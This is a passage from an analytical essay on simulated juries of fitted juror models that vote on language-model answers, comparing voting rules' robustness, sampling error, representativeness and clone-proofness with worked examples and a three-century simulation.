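The margin of victory describes the worst case, in which someone replaces exactly the jurors who matter. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) argue that it doesn't show how likely the result is to change. They compare two plurality elections with the same margin of victory, both of which *a* wins by 50 votes to 49. In the first, *a*'s supporters all rank *b* second, so *b* wins if one of them swaps their top two candidates. In the second, *a*'s supporters all rank *b* last, so one of them would have to move *b* from the bottom of the ballot to the top.

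Boehmer and colleagues replace every ballot with a random variation on it, using the Mallows noise that Kahng and colleagues applied to juror models, and find the noise level at which the original winner's chance of winning drops below 50 percent. They measure noise with a rescaled φ, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (pure chance). In a simulated jury, varying a ballot this way resembles giving a juror's seat to someone else from the same group who mostly agrees with them.

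The test used artificial elections with 100 voters and ten candidates. When the voters' rankings varied around one common order, Copeland and Borda had the most robust winners. Bucklin came next, followed by IRV and plurality. Bucklin counts first choices, then adds second choices and so on until a candidate has majority support. Even when the original ballots were random, Copeland, Borda and Bucklin winners stayed the same until the noise level reached about 0.4 on average, compared with about 0.2 for IRV and plurality. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) had also found Borda winners generally more robust than plurality winners.

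This order can reverse when the voters belong to two opposed camps, which is probably closer to a jury of traditionalists and progressives. Suppose just over half the voters rank ten candidates in one order and the rest rank them in reverse. Under IRV, the two camps' favourites are likely to reach the final round even after some noise. The losing favourite can win that round only by passing the other on ballots where nine swaps separate them. Under Copeland, the winner also faces the candidate its own camp ranks second, and a single swap on a few ballots can let that candidate beat it. Boehmer and colleagues consider Copeland's fragility here an advantage, since only the small difference in size between the camps decided the election. That seems right, because a rule gives an operator false confidence if it makes a result look secure when a few different jurors would have changed it.

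The size of the winner's lead is an imperfect guide to robustness. Boehmer and colleagues treated each Formula 1 season from 1981 to 2018 as an election in which the races rank the drivers. The champion's lead in points had a correlation of 0.66 with the noise level at which the champion could still win. In 2007, when the champion won by one point, an average of five random swaps across the season gave the title to someone else 22 percent of the time. In 1994, the champion won eight races and came second in two, but had no finish in the other six. Ten of the 12 possible swaps involving him would have cost him the title, because a driver who is already first can only move down.

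### Chance in a random draw

A random draw can change a jury much more than a few swaps within ballots. Suppose that the 30-seat example gives the exact shares of each ballot in a large population, so that T is the population's plurality winner, and that an operator draws 30 jurors from that population at random. T's lead over P in first choices is then 2 on average. Each seat adds one to the lead, subtracts one or leaves it unchanged, and the variance of the lead is

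30 × [24/30 − (2/30)²] ≈ 23.9,

which makes the standard deviation about 4.9. P finishes ahead whenever the lead is −1 or lower. A normal approximation, with the cut-off at −0.5 because the lead is a whole number, puts this about 0.51 standard deviations below the mean. The probability is about 30 percent. In another 7 or 8 percent of draws, T and P tie.

C's win is more secure under the rules that elect it. By the same approximation, C loses outright in about 22 percent of draws under Copeland or Schulze and in about 10 percent under Borda. All these figures assume that every juror model perfectly reproduces the ballot of the person it represents.

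A larger jury reduces the problem slowly. P still finishes ahead of T in first choices about 21 percent of the time with 100 jurors and 9 percent with 300. The figure falls below 5 percent at about 480 jurors and below 1 percent at about 1,000.

Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, ask how many voters must be sampled to elect the population's winner with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the margin of victory is at least a share ε of the population. Under plurality, the required sample grows in proportion to (1/ε²) log(1/δ), so halving the margin quadruples the sample. The required sample does not depend on the size of the population, so a jury for a country need not be larger than a jury for a town if their margins are the same.

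Other rules can need more jurors when there are more candidates. With *m* candidates, Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that a sample proportional to log(*m*/δ)/ε² is enough for Borda, log³(*m*/δ)/ε² for Copeland, and *m*²(*m* + log(1/δ))/ε² for IRV. IRV may need far fewer jurors than this, since Bhattacharyya and Dey prove only that the plurality figure is necessary. These expressions leave out constant factors, so they don't show which rule is most reliable with 30 jurors.

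The margin also depends on the rule. In the example's population, changing slightly more than one ballot in 30 from T to P changes the plurality winner, whereas IRV and Copeland need slightly more than two in 30. Plurality has the simplest formula, but its smaller margin quadruples the 1/ε² term compared with IRV and Copeland. An operator usually doesn't know the margin before the vote. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) also gives ways to estimate it from a sample.

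The main cost of a simulated jury is recruiting people and collecting their comparisons, because the fitted models are cheap to run. An operator who already has 1,000 models from a random sample of the population gains little by seating only 30 of them. A smaller jury is easier for a person to inspect, but it adds avoidable sampling error.

### Replacing jurors as values change

Freedman proposes a *sliding-window jury* because even a perfectly drawn jury goes out of date. In each period, the operator recruits *N* new people at random, fits a juror model to each, and removes the models that joined ω or more periods ago. Once the window is full, all ω*N* remaining models vote.

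She also derives a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the population's. Each juror is represented by the direction of their weights, a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance *W*₁ between two groups of jurors is the smallest average distance that the points would have to move to turn one group into the other. If the population moves by at most δ per period (here a distance, unlike the probability above), then

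*W*₁(jury, current population) ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

The estimation error, covered in the previous section, is the average distance between the jurors' fitted and true directions. The sampling error is the distance between the jurors' true directions and those of the whole population over the window, from which the operator drew the jurors. The last term, staleness, depends on how long ago the jurors joined. Those who joined *j* periods ago come from a population at most *j*δ away from the present one, and the average of 0, 1, …, ω − 1 is (ω − 1)/2.

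A longer window makes the jury larger but also older. Suppose that an operator recruits five people a year and the population moves by at most 0.02 a year. With Freedman's six weights per juror, known results for independent draws imply that sampling error falls at best with roughly the fifth root of the number of jurors. She expects her jury to do about as well, though she doesn't prove it. If the sampling error is exactly 1 divided by that fifth root, which is an assumption made only for illustration, the terms are:

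| Window | Jurors | Sampling error | Staleness | Total before estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.725 |
| 3 years | 15 | 0.582 | 0.020 | 0.602 |
| 6 years | 30 | 0.506 | 0.050 | 0.556 |
| 9 years | 45 | 0.467 | 0.080 | 0.547 |
| 20 years | 100 | 0.398 | 0.190 | 0.588 |

The best window here is nine years, but it would be four if the population moved by up to 0.05 a year. Sampling error is the largest error in every row, and halving it would take about 32 times as many jurors, so an operator who can afford to recruit more people each year has good reason to.

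A jury and the population can elect different answers even when their values are close. Suppose that each year one person in 60 switches from T's ballot to P's, starting from the shares in the 30-seat example. P overtakes T in the population after two years. A six-year window is on average two and a half years out of date, so, leaving chance aside, P overtakes T on the jury only after four and a half years. During the two and a half years in between, the jury still elects T, although the population would elect P.

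The bound also assumes that new recruits are a random sample of the population. If only enthusiasts volunteer, the jury can remain very different from the public however often the operator brings in new members. The bound also leaves out any new concern that the fixed basis functions don't cover, so the calculated distance can stay small while the jury's answers get worse.

### What "representative" can mean

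Freedman wants a jury to represent the people a decision affects, but does not specify what this requires. A jury might match the population's attributes, its ballots or its choice of winner, and it can do one without the others. Thirty jurors who all rank T first would elect the same plurality winner as the population in the example, even though 17 of every 30 people in that population rank T last. A jury with the right numbers of men and women, or of young and old, could still contain nobody who ranks C first.

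*Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026), a paper on court juries, calls a jury proportional for a group if the group's share of the seats is at least its share of the panel, rounded down to a whole number of seats. A group *S* from a panel *P* must therefore have at least ⌊|*J*| × |*S*| / |*P*|⌋ seats on a jury *J*. For example, ten people on a panel of 30 would get at least four seats on a jury of 12. The group can be any set of people that one side in the case wants on the jury, so nobody has to agree in advance on which attributes count.

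Two common-sense procedures fail this test. In Takatsuji's example, a panel of 100 has 70 blue members and 30 red ones, and the jury has ten seats. If each side can strike 45 people, the side that prefers blue jurors can remove all 30 red ones. If each side instead picks five jurors, the other side can fill half the seats with red jurors, though only 30 percent of the panel is red. A suitable mixture of strikes and picks guarantees both sides their share. However, disputes over what an AI system should say often have more than two sides, and there are impossibility results for those cases.

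Rounding down also leaves small groups with no guaranteed seat. To be sure of one, a group needs at least a thirtieth of the panel on a jury of 30, or a twelfth on a jury of 12. Combining attributes makes the groups smaller. Two genders, four age bands, four levels of education and three political affiliations produce 96 combinations, so a 30-seat jury must leave at least 66 of them unrepresented.

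A more basic problem is that people who share an attribute often disagree. Gordon and colleagues tested how much knowing an annotator's groups helps a model predict that annotator's ratings. A model with no information about annotators was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding their groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Group membership provided less than a third of the total improvement. Some of the rest may reflect habits, such as giving high ratings in general, but the result is still a reason not to treat one member of a group as a stand-in for another.

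The 30-seat example shows how little a quota may achieve. Suppose the population has two equally large age groups. Of every 15 older people, ten rank T first, three P and two C. Of every 15 younger people, three rank T first, eight P and four C. Although age strongly predicts the ballot here, drawing 15 jurors at random from each group only reduces the chance that P gets more first choices than T from 30 percent to about 28 percent. The effect is small because most of the variation in votes is within the age groups, and the quota fixes only the number of jurors from each group.

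People's social connections may be more informative than their demographics. Dhamal, Vallam and Narahari (2017), in *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation*, cite research that found social networks affected people's choice of party more than class, ethnicity, religion or education did. They also collected rankings on eight topics from 844 users of a Facebook app. On social topics, such as government policy, a random sample of reasonable size reproduced the group's collective ranking well enough. On personal topics, such as lifestyle, choosing representatives by their position in the network worked better. On average, two users ordered 40 percent of pairs differently on personal topics and 30 percent on social ones, so a sample could miss more disagreement on personal topics. People who install such an app are not a representative sample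 of the public, but the result suggests that the best way to choose jurors depends on the question.

Screening out jurors can also make a jury less representative. An operator may want to remove juror models with extreme preferences, perhaps because some of them come from careless answers. Moro and Van der Linden (2022), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, study a similar problem in court. In their simplest example, a tenth of the population belongs to a minority whose members are all less inclined to convict than anyone in the majority. The court draws three candidates for one seat. The plaintiff removes the candidate least likely to convict, the defendant removes the one most likely to, and the remaining candidate gets the seat. A minority member is seated only if at least two of the three candidates belong to the minority, which happens 2.8 percent of the time,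 compared with 10 percent in a simple random draw. When two groups' preferences barely overlap, many typical members of the smaller group look extreme.

An operator with fitted juror models could group people by their estimated weights instead of by demographic category, and allocate seats to those groups. Gordon and colleagues suggest a related idea, finding the different voices in a dataset without relying on recorded attributes. Grouping by weights would target the disagreement that affects the ballots, but it can only find differences that the recruits' comparisons reveal. If none of the operator's questions concerned religion, devout and secular people with otherwise similar views could end up in the same group, and a vote on blasphemy might then depend on which of them got the seats.

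## How the voting rule picks the winner

The five voting rules elect three different answers in the 30-seat example because each uses a different part of the same ballots. *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (Nunley, 2026) treats a voting rule as a way of compressing people's preferences, which keeps some information and discards the rest. When the jurors disagree, the answer a rule elects depends largely on which information it discards.

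### The information each rule uses

In the example, 13 jurors rank T > C > P, 11 rank P > C > T, and 6 rank C > P > T. Plurality counts only first choices, so T would still win if the other 17 jurors all ranked it second instead of last. IRV counts a juror's lower choices only after the higher ones have been eliminated. C is eliminated while T and P remain, so IRV never counts the 24 second choices for C. The only lower choices that affect the result are those of the six jurors who rank C first.

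Borda, Copeland and Schulze all use the full ranking. To calculate all three, it is enough to know how many jurors rank each candidate above each of the others:

| | Above T | Above P | Above C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | – | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| P | 17 | – | 11 | 28 |
| C | 17 | 19 | – | 36 |

The totals are the Borda scores, since a candidate earns one point on each ballot for every candidate ranked below it. Copeland depends only on whether each number is a majority of the 30 ballots. Schulze also starts from the majorities, but their sizes can matter only if no candidate beats all the others.

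Borda therefore treats a narrow win as only slightly better than a narrow defeat, so it can override a majority. When jurors who rank T, C, P take three of C's six seats, as in the previous section, T has 16 of the 30 first choices, but C wins the Borda count by 33 points to 32. T beats each rival by only 16 to 14, while C beats P by 19 to 11, which more than makes up for C's narrow loss to T. The other four rules elect T.

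Someone who thinks a majority should prevail will call this a mistake. A defender of Borda can reply that 14 jurors rank T last and none rank C last. But C wins only because P, which finishes a distant third, is on the slate. Without P, T would beat C by 16 to 14 under Borda as well.

### Two camps and a compromise

The pattern in the example holds more generally. Let *a* jurors rank T, C, P, let *b* rank P, C, T, and let *c* rank C, P, T, with *a* > *b* > *c*. Ignoring ties, the rules give these results:

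- Plurality elects T, which has the most first choices.
- IRV removes C, then elects P if *b* + *c* > *a* and T otherwise.
- Copeland and Schulze elect C if *b* + *c* > *a*, because C then beats T and always beats P. Otherwise T has a majority and wins.
- Borda gives C one point from every juror and a second point from each of its supporters, or *a* + *b* + 2*c* in total. T gets 2*a*. C therefore wins if *b* + 2*c* > *a*.

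So plurality and IRV always elect one camp's favourite here. Copeland and Schulze elect the compromise unless one camp has a majority, and Borda elects it even against some narrow majorities. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) gives a political example with the same three-way split, in which the plurality winner may be the most extreme candidate. Bucklin also elects the compromise in that example and in the 30-seat one, where C has 30 first and second choices combined.

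IRV would elect C if it survived the first round, because the final is a head-to-head contest and C wins every such contest. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) states that when there are three candidates and one is a Condorcet winner, IRV disagrees with Copeland and Schulze if and only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices. On a longer slate, a compromise has to survive more rounds and may be eliminated in any of them.

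*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) cites research showing that IRV and Condorcet methods typically elect the same candidate in public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 99.63 percent of 538 American ranked-choice elections and 98.69 percent of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.62 percent of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service. A simulated jury may resemble those polls more than a public election, because ties are more likely with 30 jurors than with thousands of voters. The contest also differs from a council election when an operator has deliberately made the slate divisive.

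When the methods disagree, *A Majority Rule Philosophy* defends IRV by distinguishing core support from broad support. It argues that IRV gives weight to core support, which comes from voters who don't prefer another major candidate. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, the Condorcet winner had the broadest support but the least core support, while the IRV winner had the most core support and the second-broadest support. In the 30-seat example, C is not a major candidate under IRV, so C's six supporters count towards P's total of 17.

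Core support seems more important for a politician, who needs committed allies to govern, than for a language model's answer, but ignoring it is still risky. A language model can easily write an answer that says so little that nobody objects, and Copeland or Schulze will elect that answer if it beats each of the others. The six jurors who rank C first are some evidence that C is more than an empty compromise. If those six had supported P instead, C would have no first choices but would still beat T by 17 to 13, given the same second choices from P's camp.

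### When the rule makes no difference

With two candidates, all five rules reduce to a majority vote. With more, Borda is the only rule under which a candidate ranked first by a majority can lose. This can happen even if everyone in that majority submits the same ranking, as the 16 jurors who ranked T, C, P did.

How large a majority has to be before Borda must follow it depends on the length of the slate. The worst case for the majority's favourite is that all the other jurors rank it last and rank the majority's second choice first. If the majority is a share *s* of the jury and there are *m* candidates, the favourite averages *s*(*m* − 1) points per juror. Its rival averages *s*(*m* − 2) + (1 − *s*)(*m* − 1). The favourite is ahead only if

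*s* > (*m* − 1)/*m*.

With three candidates, at least 21 of 30 jurors must share a first choice to guarantee that it wins under Borda, and with ten candidates, at least 28 must. The worst case behind these thresholds may be rare, but an operator who adds candidates makes it easier for the Borda winner to differ from the majority's first choice.

Noothigattu and colleagues found a condition under which many rules agree even without a majority. Candidate *a* *swap-dominates* candidate *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. If π(σ) is the share of jurors with ranking σ, and σᵃᵇ is that ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged, the condition is

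π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every σ that places *a* above *b*.

If *a* swap-dominates *b*, no anonymous, neutral and monotonic voting rule can elect *b* without also electing *a* as a joint winner. Anonymous means that the rule treats all jurors alike, and neutral means that it treats all candidates alike. Monotonic means that moving a winner up the ballots can't make it lose or turn a loser into a winner. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Bucklin all have these properties.

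The proof starts from the assumption that *b* wins and *a* loses. Wherever a ranking with *a* above *b* is more common than the same ranking with the two candidates swapped, we swap them on the surplus ballots. Each swap moves *b* up and *a* down, so by monotonicity *b* still wins and *a* still loses. But the new profile is the old one with the two names switched, so a neutral rule must now elect *a*, which is a contradiction.

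A candidate that swap-dominates all the others is therefore a winner under every such rule. Schulze elects it too, because it does at least as well as any rival against each third candidate. The proof doesn't cover IRV, which is not monotonic, but the conclusion still holds because the candidate has at least as many first choices as any other in every round. It can be eliminated only if all the remaining candidates are tied.

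For example, suppose that 8 jurors rank C > T > P, 6 rank C > P > T, 5 rank T > C > P, 5 rank P > C > T, 3 rank T > P > C, and 3 rank P > T > C. All six possible rankings occur and C has only 14 of the 30 first choices, but C swap-dominates both rivals and wins under all five rules. In the original 30-seat profile, no candidate swap-dominates another. C does not swap-dominate T because 13 jurors rank T > C > P and none rank C > T > P.

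The condition holds for profiles like the summary of society that Noothigattu and colleagues use, in which each candidate's utility varies independently around one typical value, with the same spread for every candidate. A candidate with a higher typical utility is then more likely to be ranked above one with a lower typical utility, wherever the other candidates are ranked. They proved this for two standard models of this variation, Thurstone-Mosteller and Plackett-Luce, neither of which can represent groups of voters with opposed preferences.

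The Moral Machine data give only limited evidence that the assumption does little harm in practice. In 3,000 test cases, the option with the highest average utility matched the Borda winner 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. But Noothigattu and colleagues compared it only with Borda, so the test doesn't show how often plurality or Copeland would have chosen a different option. Their simulated voters also all came from a single cluster of preferences, which makes agreement more likely than it would be on a polarised jury.

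### Copies of the same answer

A language model may fill a slate with versions of one answer. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tested twenty leading models on requests that people would answer in many different ways, and all of the models lacked variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 100 open-ended questions and a sampling method meant to increase diversity. Even so, 61.2 percent of pairs of responses from the same model had a similarity score above 0.8. Using several models to write the slate may not help much, since responses from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82.

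More recent evidence suggests that the models can produce more varied work than they usually do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Poems in common forms and on common subjects were often repetitive, but very large samples also contained novel ones, and unusual prompts brought the variety close to that of human writers. Freedman's practice of asking for answers that differ in specified ways therefore seems sensible, though it can't guarantee a slate without duplicates.

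Candidates are *clones* if every juror ranks them next to each other. A rule is *independent of clones*, or clone-proof, if adding or removing a clone doesn't change the result, except that one clone may win in place of another. Tideman introduced this requirement in 1987.

Plurality fails the independence of clones criterion because clones split their supporters' votes. Suppose the model writes two versions of T, and seven of T's 13 supporters put one version first while six prefer the other. The other 17 jurors rank both versions last. P now has the most first choices, 11, so plurality elects P instead of T.

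Borda's weakness is different. Suppose instead that the model adds a copy, T′, that all 30 jurors rank immediately below T:

| Seats | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | T | T′ | C | P |
| 11 | P | C | T | T′ |
| 6 | C | P | T | T′ |

Since every juror ranks T above T′, T gains 30 points and rises from 26 to 56. C gains only 17 points, one from each juror who ranks it above T and T′, and rises from 36 to 53. T therefore wins, although no juror has changed how they rank T, C and P.

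The IRV and Copeland winners don't change in either case. When T's supporters split, one version of T ties with C for the fewest first choices, at six each. Freedman's version of IRV handles ties by following every possible order of elimination and accepting any candidate that wins in at least one of them. Here P wins whichever of the two is eliminated first. When every juror ranks T′ just below T, T′ has no first choices and drops out immediately. C beats P and both versions of T, so Copeland still elects C.

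But Copeland is not independent of clones in general, because it counts victories and a candidate can gain victories by beating its own clones. In a profile that Noothigattu and colleagues use for another purpose, half the jurors rank *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and half rank *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Copeland elects *x*, which beats *u* and *v* and ties with the others. If the operator removes *u* and *v*, which are clones of *x*, the winner is *y*, because *x* no longer beats any candidate and *y* still beats *w*.

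Freedman made IRV her main rule because language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), IRV was the only clone-proof rule among the well-known ones Tideman examined. Because IRV can reject a Condorcet winner, Tideman proposed Ranked Pairs, which accepts head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Ranked Pairs and Schulze are both clone-proof and elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

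A clone-proof rule can still pick the worse version of an answer. Suppose the slate contains two versions of P. Of the 11 jurors who favour P, six put P₁ first and five put P₂ first, and everyone else prefers P₂ to P₁. Under IRV, P₂ is eliminated first, and its five votes go to P₁. C is eliminated next, its six votes also go to P₁, and P₁ beats T by 17 to 13. If P₁ contains a factual error that P₂ doesn't, the jury selects the version with the error even though 24 of the 30 jurors prefer the other one.

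*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) shows that both IRV and Schulze can fail in this way, though Schulze's failure in the paper's example is only a tie between two versions, one of which a majority prefers. The paper's general remedy groups the clones, uses the chosen rule to pick a group, and then applies the same rule within that group until one candidate is left. In the example with two versions of P, the remedy elects C rather than just replacing P₁ with P₂. Answers are clones if every juror ranks them next to each other, even if they read differently. Every juror ranks C next to the two versions of P, so the three answers form a larger group. IRV picks that group over T by 17 to 13, and within it picks C over the versions of P by 19 to 11.

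### When copies are not exact

On a real jury, two similar answers are rarely next to each other on every ballot, because a juror who cares about one phrase may put a third answer between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found that no clone-proof rule can fully protect against these near-copies.

When the winner is removed, its clone or near-clone should win. No rule that follows the majority when two candidates remain can always meet this requirement. Suppose that, in a jury of 31, 15 jurors rank *a*, *b*, *c*, another 15 rank *c*, *b*, *a*, and one ranks *a*, *c*, *b*. Then *b* and *c* are exact clones, because they are adjacent on every ballot, and *a* and *b* are near-clones, because they are adjacent on 30 of the 31. If *a* wins, removing it should make *b* win, but *c* beats *b* by 16 to 15. If *b* wins, removing it should make *c* win, but *a* beats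 *c* by 16 to 15. If *c* wins, removing it should make *b* win, but *a* beats *b* by 16 to 15.

A weaker requirement is that the operator can remove at least one of the two near-copies without changing the result, again counting a win for either as a win for both. With four or more candidates, IRV, Ranked Pairs and Schulze can violate even this. But Ranked Pairs and Schulze always satisfy it when there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the near-copies is not that winner and removing it doesn't change who wins.

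Delemazure also measured how often copies affect the result in practice. The data included 2,581 votes from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five people ranking four statements. Exact clones appeared in 36.5 percent of these votes, compared with 17.3 percent of votes with randomly generated rankings. The table gives the share of pairs for which removing either candidate left the result unchanged, by the same standard used for clones. Near-copies are pairs that at most a fifth of the voters separated in their rankings.

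| Rule | Exact copies, Habermas Machine | Near-copies, Habermas Machine | Near-copies, Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

The clone-proof rules also did better with near-copies, so their advantage doesn't depend on every juror ranking the copies next to each other. Delemazure left out Schulze but expected it to behave much like Ranked Pairs. The Habermas Machine figures come from groups of five, where one dissenting ballot is a fifth of the vote, and from slates of four answers. Borda and plurality could do much worse than these figures suggest on a slate of ten with six versions of one answer.

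### The objection from 99 neutral answers

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to clone-proofness as a reason for choosing Schulze. They call the property brittle because it applies only to exact clones. Delemazure's proofs support this objection, but the measurements suggest the property is still useful.

Their other objection is that ignoring copies can harm minorities. Suppose that a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and that voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 as one, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Chooi and colleagues think the insult's rarity is a sign that it is a fringe view, and they would let a group block a statement if the group is large enough and prefers enough of the alternatives.

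The example shows that clone-proofness doesn't always protect minorities, but it isn't why the neutral statements lose. If 16 of 30 jurors rank the insult first, it also wins under plurality, which is not clone-proof. Under plurality, the insult could win with only ten first choices if the other 20 jurors split their votes among the 99 neutral statements. IRV would combine those 20 votes behind one neutral statement, which would beat the insult 20 to 10. Clone-proofness therefore protects a minority that most jurors sympathise with.

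Of the five rules, only Borda can elect a neutral statement when a majority of 16 jurors ranks the insult first. If all the jurors order the 99 neutral statements in the same way and the other 14 jurors rank the insult last, the best neutral statement gets 2,954 points and the insult gets 1,584. This happens because Borda favors the kind of statement with more copies. If the model had written 99 insulting statements and one neutral one, and 16 jurors had preferred the neutral one, Borda would have elected an insult by the same margin.

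The dispute therefore depends on whether the number of copies of a statement is evidence of its acceptability. Chooi and colleagues recognise that the statements must come from a carefully chosen source that voters broadly accept. If a model is trained or prompted for that purpose, frequency may be a reasonable guide. But the studies of repetitive output suggest that frequency often reflects a model's tendencies, which no juror has endorsed. It seems safer to use a clone-proof rule and protect minorities separately than to rely on the model to repeat the right answers.

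### Properties that conflict

In the 30-seat example, C is both the Condorcet winner and the candidate with the fewest first choices. A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner therefore can't also guarantee that the candidate with the fewest first choices never wins, though both properties are attractive. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* reports that Condorcet methods often elected the candidate with the fewest first choices in its simulations, which IRV never does.

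Any rule that follows the majority between two candidates must also sometimes change its winner when a losing candidate is removed. In the earlier circle, T beats C, C beats P, and P beats T. If a rule elects T, removing C leaves P to beat T. If it elects C or P, removing one of the losers likewise changes the winner. This result is closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which Nunley summarises as showing that no ranked voting system can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable criteria.

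Another defect of IRV is that it is not monotonic. Suppose that 11 jurors rank X, Y, Z, 8 rank Y, Z, X, 2 rank Y, X, Z, and 9 rank Z, X, Y. Z drops out, and X beats Y by 20 to 10. Now suppose that the two jurors who rank Y, X, Z move X to first place. Y drops out instead, its eight ballots go to Z, and Z beats X by 17 to 13. X loses because two jurors came to like it more. This would be awkward for a jury whose members the operator updates as values change.

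The five rules have these properties:

| Property | Plurality | IRV | Borda | Copeland | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects a majority's first choice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elects any Condorcet winner | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never elects a candidate that loses every head-to-head contest | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never elects the candidate with the fewest first choices | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
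| Independent of exact clones | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Monotonic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The properties are not equally important for a simulated jury, so counting the entries would be a poor way to choose a rule. Plurality is the easiest rule to explain, and mistakes in the lower half of a ballot can't affect it. But it tends to split support among similar answers, which is a serious problem when a language model writes the slate.

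Borda has the best theoretical support when juror models make random errors. In Nunley's simulations, 100 simulated voters voted repeatedly on laws that affected each of them differently. No rule was best in every setting, but Borda produced the highest average benefit and the most equal benefits in most settings. The voters knew exactly how each law would affect them, and they chose among four distinct proposals. Borda is therefore better suited to a short slate from which the operator has removed duplicates. The operator has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates, and that decision can change the winner.

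IRV suits an operator who expects many duplicate candidates and wants the winner to have committed supporters. Anyone can check a Copeland result from a table of head-to-head results, but Copeland often ends in a tie when there is no Condorcet winner. Schulze elects the same candidate as Copeland when there is a Condorcet winner, usually avoids the tie when there isn't, and is independent of exact clones. Those properties make it the most suitable of the five for finding a compromise on a slate written by a language model. But it is still a majority rule, so 16 jurors who agree on a first choice can decide the vote however much the other 14 dislike that choice.

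## Experiments that vary the jury and the voting rule together

To test how the jury and the voting rule work together, an experiment needs several juries that vote on the same slate, with each jury's ballots counted under every rule. Freedman ran such an experiment with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

### Jurors from three centuries

She gave each century's population two outlooks and set each outlook's average weights by hand. The weights follow a broad historical claim that people in earlier periods cared more about proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and less about equality. Jurors' weights vary around their outlook's average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of the six concerns.

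The jurors vote using estimates of these weights, so their votes are affected by the fitting errors covered earlier. Freedman fits the estimates to each juror's choices in 20 comparisons, drawn at random from 168 pairs of answers to six other questions. She penalises large weights because a juror's 20 choices can be perfectly consistent with one another, in which case the best-fitting weights would grow without limit.

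The slates contain ten answers to each of three questions: whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether marriage should be a lifelong union headed by the husband, and whether the state should punish witchcraft. Claude Opus 5 wrote every answer to fit a target profile on the six concerns. Some profiles were identical, so that each slate would include near-clones. Two fresh copies of the model then rated the answers without seeing the targets. They gave the same rating 93 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point. The ratings are consistent, but the same model wrote and rated the answers, and human readers might find other concerns in the text.

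Each jury has 30 jurors. Three of the four jury types draw all their jurors from a single century, and the fourth draws ten from each of the three centuries. For each of the 12 combinations of jury type and question, Freedman drew 200 juries, with new jurors every time, and counted each jury's ballots under plurality, IRV, Borda and Copeland. Ties go to the answer with the lowest number on the slate. Because the ballots are the same under all four rules, any difference between the winners for one jury can only come from the rule.

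### Where the rules agreed

The four rules have the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine single-century combinations, but in only one of the three mixed ones. The table also gives the mean rank correlation between jurors, which is 1 when all the ballots are identical and near 0 when two jurors' ballots have little in common on average.

| Jury | Mean rank correlation | Combinations where all four rules agree |
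|---|---|---|
| 16th and 21st centuries | 0.4 or higher | 4 of 6 |
| 20th century | 0.08–0.09 | 3 of 3 |
| Mixed | below 0.1 | 1 of 3 |

On women's rights, the mixed jury's ballots most often elect response 6 under plurality and IRV, and response 8 under Borda and Copeland.

Response 6 is a flat refusal on religious grounds. It argues that heaven set man over woman, that separate votes and property would turn wives against their husbands, and that keeping women out of politics protects their virtue. Response 8 is a qualified yes. It argues that women who ran munitions factories and hospitals in wartime have "earned a voice in the nation they served", and that Parliament should give them the vote in orderly steps without yielding to street protest. Because this argument rests on service to the nation, it gives no reason to enfranchise a woman who did no war work. The response also does not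 address most other legal rights.

Freedman planned response 8 as a position that grants women civil but not political rights. The answer Claude wrote grants them the vote, and the raters gave it +1 on equality instead of the planned 0. So the two pairs of rules select opposite answers on whether women should vote, which is a much larger difference than one between two similar compromises.

The ratings explain much of the split. Response 8 is one of only two answers on the slate with no negative rating on any concern. Response 6 has +2 on authority and −2 on equality, so jurors tend to score it very high or very low. The average sixteenth-century traditionalist from the blasphemy example ranks response 8 sixth and scores it 4.1 points below response 6. The loyalty weight doesn't affect this gap, since both answers have +1 on loyalty. The average twenty-first-century progressive ranks response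 8 fourth or fifth and puts response 6 among the bottom three.

Response 8 therefore resembles C in the 30-seat example, the compromise that few jurors rank first but many can accept. The average twentieth-century liberal does rank Response 8 first, but only ten jurors on the mixed jury come from the twentieth century, and only some of those are liberals.

### Diversity as a predictor

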